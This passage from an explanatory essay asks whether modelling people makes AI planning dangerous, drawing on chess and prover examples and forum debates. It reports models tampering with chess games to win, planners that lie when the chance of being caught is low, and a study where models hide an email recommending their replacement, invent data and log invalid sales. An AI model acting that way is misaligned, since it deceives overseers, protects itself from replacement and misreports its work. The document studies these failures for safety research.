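| Model | Wins at Truth and Deception |
|---|---|
| Before game training | 49.6% |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 79.9% |
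| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 82.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model with no game training | 75.5% |

After practising noughts and crosses, which involves no hidden information or persuasion, the model did much better at a game about deception. Most of the gain probably has a simple explanation, which is that the untrained model may have had trouble taking part in a game at all. It also won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, while every specialist won over 97%. Ordinary instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, produced most of the same improvement. When the three specialists played Truth and Deception against each other, the negotiation specialist did best, winning 55.8% of its games, while the noughts-and-crosses specialist won 48.7%.

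*SPIRAL* therefore shows that some reasoning skills carry over between games and mathematics, but it gives little evidence about whether mathematics teaches a model to manipulate people. Researchers could test this by giving one of two similar models much more training in mathematics, then comparing how well each predicts and persuades people.

### What the restriction would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant, who proposed leaving out human models, also point out that a system that has learned nothing about people is hard to use well. Even if an AI could prove any theorem or manufacture anything atom by atom, giving people access to it would not necessarily lead to a future they wanted. Somebody would still have to turn each vague wish into an exact specification, and exact specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Copying some aspects of human thinking may also be the best way to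 perform well at many tasks, in which case developers who avoided it would fall behind.

The restriction would also be hard to maintain completely. A transport network is for human passengers, so describing the task gives the system some information about people. Even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever designed it.

Hubinger thought STEM AI might still produce enormous benefits, such as cures for major illnesses, but would be unsuitable for most other work. It could not help with alignment research, because aligning an AI with people involves thinking about them. Its discoveries might therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to control. He also noted that a system that considered only scientific problems could still create one that considered everything else.

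Arbital calls its own version "a very severe restriction". The AI would need to detect reliably when it was modelling a person, or something that people had partly affected. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject before the AI modelled it, but they could not keep up with an AI that tried to model people in some new setting every second. The programmers would still have to solve most of the other problems of controlling an advanced AI.

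In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that it would be shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a strong reply to the claim that preventing an AI from modelling people removes the danger. It does not affect the case for independent review, because a system can learn to produce designs that merely look good even if it does not plan to deceive the reviewers.

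A strict ban on human models would also rule out human oversight, which is a useful way of finding mistakes. If people inspect a system's reasoning and correct it, the system will probably learn about them in order to satisfy them.

A planner without a model of people also couldn't take their welfare into account. Thorstad writes that the many uses of money are not enough reason to rob a bank, even for someone who could get away with it. The welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also count. The robot that treats the technician as an obstacle can't give any weight to such reasons. If the door happened to close with the technician inside, the robot would still lock it, because its model doesn't distinguish a trapped person from one who is free to leave.

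### Necessary, sufficient or an amplifier

A planner can harm people without modelling them, since a locked door or a shortage of electricity affects them whether or not it predicted their reactions. A planner that finds a deception by searching must make some prediction of how people will respond. But a system can also mislead people without searching for a way to do it, as Cicero did when it copied excuses from human players.

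Modelling people is also not enough to make planning dangerous. Maia predicts human moves well, but it can only use its predictions to play chess. If the robot had neither a lock nor a screen, its chance of finishing would still be 35%, even with a perfect model of the technician's mind.

Modelling people amplifies the danger of planning when people's decisions prevent a planner from getting a higher score and the planner can influence those decisions. The effect should be largest for a planner that represents beliefs, because it can devise manipulations that nobody has tried. The size of the effect in practice is unknown, because none of these studies compares planners that differ only in whether they model people.

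The same ability can also reduce harm. The robot could use its model of the technician to choose the most convincing false message, but if its objective gave weight to what the technician wanted, it could instead use the model to work out that the technician needed to shut it down for repairs, and choose a convenient time to stop.

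## Other explanations: reach into the world, generality and the objective

A planner that models people usually differs from a theorem prover in other ways. It may have more actions available, rely on rougher predictions, or make changes that outlast its task. Any of these differences could instead cause the danger that some researchers attribute to modelling people.

### Several features that change together

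The table compares six kinds of planner. "Prover" means a specialised program such as HyperTree Proof Search. The last column describes a language model that can use a computer and write to people.

| | A* route finder | Prover | Chess engine | Poker program | Cicero | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents in the search | None | None | One, assumed | One or more, assumed | Six, predicted from human games | Any number, some unknown |
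| Hidden information | No | No | No | Other players' cards | Private talks, secret orders | Almost everywhere |
| Shared interests | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | None with two players | Some | Some |
| Action set | A few roads | Unlimited tactics | Dozens of legal moves | Fold, call or bet any amount | Orders and English messages | Whatever its tools allow |
| Accuracy of the rules | As good as the map | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact for the board, estimated for people | Mostly estimated |
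| What outlasts the task | Nothing | A proof on file | Nothing | Chips won or lost | Players' memories | Payments, contracts, files |
| Range of tasks | Routes | Formal proofs | Chess | Poker | Diplomacy | Very wide |

The route finder and the general agent are at opposite ends of almost every row, but the other systems don't fit on a single line between them because their order depends on the row. The prover comes before the chess engine by number of other agents, but after it by size of action set, because there is no limit to the tactics the prover can write. Hidden information doesn't necessarily increase with the number of agents either. A game of patience has no opponent but hides most of the cards, whereas chess hides nothing from either player. Fog of War chess has the same number of players as ordinary chess but hides far more than poker does.

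Proof search, game playing and planning among people therefore differ in several separate ways. Developers tend to change many of these at once, because an agent that works with people has to exchange messages, know about many subjects and tolerate some bad predictions. So we can't tell which difference matters by comparing a prover with a general agent, just as we can't tell whether weight or speed makes lorries more deadly by comparing a lorry with a bicycle.

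Changing one or two rows of the table and keeping the rest is more informative. Chess engines have a prover's exact rules and closed task but add an opponent, and they have not been dangerous. Two-player poker programs also add hidden cards and bluffing, and they have not been dangerous either. The presence of another agent in the search is therefore a poor explanation of danger by itself. The remaining candidates are further down the table.

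### From chess to the galaxy

Richard Ngo looked for the dividing line among tasks instead of programs. His reply to Raemon tried the argument about curing cancer on nine tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
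- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

Since the argument fails for the first task and Ngo was willing to grant it for the last, something must change in between. One candidate is agency, roughly the tendency to pursue goals in the world over long periods. People need a lot of agency to cure a disease, but Ngo suspected that this reflects a human weakness. Human brains are so badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking that simple programs beat people at chess, and he asked why less agentic systems couldn't also beat people at curing cancer.

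DaemonicSigil answered that a task is probably safe to automate if it is easy or isolated from the real world. Chess is both, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a billion-dollar company is hard and entangled with the world. A commenter asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level, and nobody could give an exact threshold. In reply, one commenter suggested that a program might safely found a billion-dollar company if it only traded shares very well. If the company had to sell a real product in an established industry, the program would have to outwit its competitors and could then easily realise that it could outwit people in general, so this defence of isolation also relies on the role of other agents.

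Isolation has another weakness because the description of a task doesn't limit how a system goes about it. One commenter pointed out that a person told to win at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish rather than study chess. Chess programs play chess only because their programmers fully described the moves they could consider. Another commenter imagined asking an unrestricted planner for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It might advise opening with the queen's pawn, or hinting at knowledge of an affair by asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid.

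Ngo accepted that a highly agentic AI would misbehave on almost any task, so he thought we could learn little about particular tasks from its misbehaviour. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. As in his dialogue with Yudkowsky, he appealed to evolution, arguing that although humans took over the world before proving the Riemann hypothesis, an AI might do the two in the opposite order. A commenter objected that the human order might only reflect what people wanted to do, since few ever tried to prove the hypothesis.

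### An isolated task for a general system

Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified case, and steered the project towards a similar situation in the full problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

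Few tasks are more isolated than this one, since the hypothesis does not refer to people, money or machines. But work on it has still involved other agents. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt from earlier that year, in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the vetting to 60 other copies of itself.

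In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) takes the proof as support for something like Ngo's hope. Snider considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the world at large, because such an AI might help solve alignment. Claude worked on the problem for weeks with little supervision, with no reports of it breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's proof. In the comments, one reader asked how research on this scale differs from acting independently. Another thought the news was excellent only if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If alignment is much harder, this reader argued, the same AI would speed up the development of more powerful systems long before it made AI safe.

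One uneventful success is limited evidence about what a general system will do when it gets stuck. Minsky imagined a machine that turned the planet into computing equipment. A commenter on Raemon's post explained that such a plan would be attractive only when the direct route is too hard, because anyone with enough resources and a clear path to the solution would just solve the problem. Claude evidently had enough computing power in November. Its earlier failure is more relevant, because it had no path to a proof then and settled for an improved result on the related problem.

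A general system can also reach the world through its answer. Lean files can contain programs as well as proofs, and someone who compiles 17 million lines of them runs code that nobody has read. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran their proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They would have had much less reason for this precaution with a specialised prover that picked from a fixed list of tactics.

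Eliezer Yudkowsky was concerned about the method. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He argued that the techniques behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that may reach that level. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests instead that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. On either view, the isolation of the task gives no protection by itself, because the risk depends on what else the system, or the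 process that produced it, can do.

### Do chess programs have goals?

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* objects to *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a commenter, the essay's point is that a superintelligent AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board. The poster replies that a chess program isn't trying to win. It doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, look for more games to win, or bait weak players into mistakes. "Trying to win" does describe its choices among legal moves. But many goals would lead to the same choices, and only a few of them would also look like trying to win away from the board. Training rewards nothing away from the board, so the poster sees no mechanism that would select those few.

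One of these examples is out of date. The versions of Leela that volunteers trained for handicap games do set problems for weaker players, because their training rewarded it, though they still do so only with chess moves.

A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay replied that chess programs do pursue goals, but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check whether any could kill people. A chess move consists of a starting square and a destination, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 moves, plus a choice of piece when a pawn promotes. By contrast, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is too many to check. The staff member gave this as a key reason why alignment is hard for general systems, and guessed that most theorem provers are safe too, although it depends on how their makers build them.

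The number of outputs a program has is only a rough guide to what those outputs can do. If a program controls the gates of a dam and can only answer "open" or "close", checking both answers in advance achieves little, because whether "open" floods the valley depends on the water level that day. Chess moves are safe because each one only moves a piece, whatever came before it.

The poster later rejected the number of outputs as the criterion, for a different reason. A language model has practically unlimited outputs, but the poster expected that training one to play chess well would not make it want to win at anything else. On this view, the narrowness of the training mattered. Another commenter pointed to what each system can represent. The Go program AlphaGo could represent little besides the board, whereas GPT-4o, trained on a vast amount of text, had learned to get users' approval by flattering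 them.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "goal". The poster uses it to mean an aim with a simple description that holds everywhere, while the staff member uses it to mean whatever a system steers towards in its own domain. Suppose a chess engine's programmers added a legal move that removed the opponent's queen, and included it in the search's rules. The engine would play it at the first opportunity. The staff member could say that the engine was pursuing victory by every available means, and the poster could say that it was playing a slightly different game, but neither would be surprised. They would disagree about a system whose abilities went beyond anything its training had covered, but chess engines are never in that situation.

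### Side effects on the computer

A small action set also seems less secure when we include the computer the program runs on. Critics of the idea that goal-directed systems seek power have pointed out that chess and Go programs never shut down other software to free up memory for themselves, however creative their play becomes. One response was that a tree search would never find this strategy, although a program evolved by trial and error might. There was a precedent in noughts and crosses, where an evolved program had learned to create a board so large that its rivals crashed trying to process it.

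A more detailed reply described how a program like AlphaZero might do something similar. A tree search uses a lot of memory. When a computer runs out, its operating system shuts down a program to free some, and that program isn't always the one that used too much. If it shut down a program other than the search, the search would have more memory and could examine more positions. Positions that tended to cause this would lead to better play, and training might gradually favour the style of search that reached them.

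In this story the program never represents the other software, or even the computer. It has only its usual actions, but they have a side effect that improves its score. Its action set therefore includes its use of memory, power and time.

The story is hypothetical and depends on several details. AlphaZero's network might be unable to detect the benefit among random variations in its results, and a fixed limit on memory would prevent the whole sequence. Sceptics concluded that reading the source code is more useful than general theories about goals. The example still narrows the claim that a chess engine can affect only the board. An engine's search considers only the board, but if its training rewards actual wins on a physical machine, the training can respond to anything that affects those wins.

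### Why ruthless search is acceptable in chess

In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) that the danger comes from how a system finds its actions. An AI that could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science, could not be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks that in practice the AI must either imitate people who already know what to do or search for actions that achieve its goals, which is called consequentialist planning.

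Byrnes holds that such a search is ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent this, because it turns mild objectives into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a search for whatever makes happiness most probable, which might be forcing drugs on the person. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose the programmers want honesty, but the objective penalizes only lies that are detected. The planner gains 1 point by lying and loses 10 points if it is caught. If there is a 5% chance of being caught, lying is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average, so the planner lies. It tells the truth only when the chance is above 10%.

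Byrnes is nevertheless happy for ruthless planners to play chess or design chips. A chess engine will give up its queen, or all its pawns, whenever that improves its chances, and this troubles nobody because the pieces have no value apart from the result. The objective "win" covers nearly everything that people want from a chess move, but there is no such objective for running a company. On this account, the danger comes from things that people care about and the planner can affect, but the objective leaves out. A chess engine with the same search is harmless because it can't affect anything of that kind.

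Modelling people plays a smaller part in this explanation. In the example of the lie, the planner's reason to lie came from its objective. The planner also needs to estimate how likely it is to be caught, and a better model of the supervisor would improve that estimate.

Byrnes exempts today's language models from most of this because he thinks they get almost all their abilities from imitating human writing, and people are mostly not ruthless. He is still pessimistic, because he expects that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will eventually turn to consequentialist planning, either by changing language models or by replacing them. He imagines AI systems working in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need a method for deciding which new ideas to keep. He argues that this method would have to judge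 ideas by their consequences, and that it would gradually displace whatever the systems had learned from people.

A commenter replied that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training, and that a planner built on top of human imitation might keep human-like aims. The commenter also thought that perfect imitators of people would invent things, since people do.

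The Riemann proof, nine months later, counts against the idea that language models must stay close to what people already know. Either imitation can achieve more than Byrnes expected, or other kinds of training already contribute more to these models' ability, which would bring the danger he warned about closer. Mathematics is also a favourable case for the sealed box, because Lean can check proofs by fixed rules without having goals, although it can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

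### Where a training episode ends

An objective also covers a span of time. Reinforcement learning divides training into episodes, such as single games, and rewards a system only for what happens within each one. A prover trained like AlphaZero would learn from a planning process, but nothing that happened after the current theorem would affect its reward. Researchers who discussed such a prover disagreed about whether to call it a consequentialist, and one suggested that where developers set the boundaries between episodes would matter a great deal in practice.

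Suppose each proof takes a prover 10 minutes. It can also spend 15 minutes connecting to a second computer, after which each proof takes 5 minutes. Connecting raises the total time from 10 minutes to 20 if an episode is one proof, but lowers it from 100 minutes to 65 if an episode is ten proofs. It saves time whenever an episode contains more than three proofs. Training on single proofs would therefore teach the prover not to connect, and training on batches of ten would teach it to connect, even though the theorems, the available actions and the objective of finishing quickly are the same.

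The power-seeking theorem doesn't show this difference, because it assumes the agent maximizes its average score over unlimited time. Short episodes limit what training rewards, but they don't determine how a system will act if its developers later let it keep notes or tools from one task to the next.

### General models at the chessboard

In chess, the system can change while the task stays the same. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) follows GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that could save tools in a library as it gained experience. With an empty library, it chose its moves directly, lost a pawn for nothing and lost the game. It soon wrote a chess engine. In a later game, the engine picked every move and delivered checkmate on move 42. Both games were against Stockfish at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 20. The commenter on Raemon's post had predicted something close to this, that a capable general system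 asked to win at chess would get an engine instead of studying chess. The library also lets the system reuse work from one game in the next, as the second computer did for the prover.

Writing an engine is a reasonable way to win if the rules allow it. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would also try to win by unreasonable means. Fortune (2025) reports that the models were told to win as Black against Stockfish, and that some tampered with the game. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) reports hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025.

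| Model | Attempts to cheat without prompting | After extra prompting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 37% of trials | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% of trials | |
| GPT-4o | None reported | Some |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None reported | Some |

The percentages come from Schneier on Security. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* puts R1's rate at roughly one game in ten. In one losing position, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly.

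The isolation of the task can't explain these results, because a chess engine in the same position would have lost. Unlike the engine, the language models could do things other than make chess moves. But a large action set wasn't enough to cause tampering, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played in the same test and didn't tamper with the game until the researchers nudged them. Tampering also didn't depend on a model of the opponent's mind, because it changed the game itself, and knowing Stockfish's beliefs or aims wouldn't have helped.

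That leaves differences between the models. Palisade Research had expected that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning would pursue goals more relentlessly and get around obstacles even when people didn't want them to. Both models that tampered unprompted were trained this way. But they also differed from the other two in general ability, so the comparison can't show whether they tampered because they had a stronger drive to win or because they were better at noticing another way to win.

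Critics also questioned whether the behaviour was cheating. The models had no instruction to play fairly, part of the prompt encouraged them to look around, and a programmer testing Stockfish might interfere with a game without doing anything wrong. The researchers also tried versions without that encouragement. Others replied that the models know the rules of chess and that most of them didn't tamper in the default version, which suggests that tampering was not the obvious reading of the request. The study is better evidence of how models interpret an instruction to win than of any hostility to the people who gave it. The poster doubted that chess training could produce a general wish to win, but these models didn't need one because the instruction supplied the goal.

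### Unintended high scores outside chess

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied similar behaviour in eight settings, none of them chess. Specification gaming means scoring highly through an action the developers or users did not intend. The table describes five of these settings.

| Setting | Unintended way to do well |
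|---|---|
| Customer service | Send the rating link less often to angry customers |
| Data entry | Invent an answer to a question that is missing |
| Email assistant | Hide an email that recommends a replacement assistant |
| Sales | Record an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Programming | Write code to satisfy a test that is wrong |

Every leading model they tested did this at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least often.

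They also compared four pairs of models, each consisting of an earlier model and a later one that developers had made from it using reinforcement learning for reasoning. This comparison is cleaner than Palisade's because the two models in a pair share most of their training. The later model gamed its task more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase was 56% from DeepSeek's V3 to its R1, which had also tampered at chess. Ability still accounts for some of the difference, because several of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them.

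The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. If a model had gamed 10% of tasks of each kind before this training, it would game about 40% of the programming tasks and 14% of the others afterwards. The training included many mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. These are the isolated tasks that seem safest on Ngo's list, yet the models became somewhat more willing to mislead in sales and customer service. Some of the models had also trained on a broader range of tasks, so mathematics and programming may not explain all of the change.

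More reasoning before answering had a weaker effect. All six models gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw made gaming much rarer but did not eliminate it. Giving the model a way to abandon an impossible task had a similar effect.

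Modelling people seemed to make little difference to where the behaviour was most common. Average rates were highest on easy programming problems with a wrong test, when recording sales, and on multiple-choice questions where the model learned that a particular wrong answer would score best. Only the sales setting involved colleagues and customers, and the model could reach its quota there without persuading any of them.
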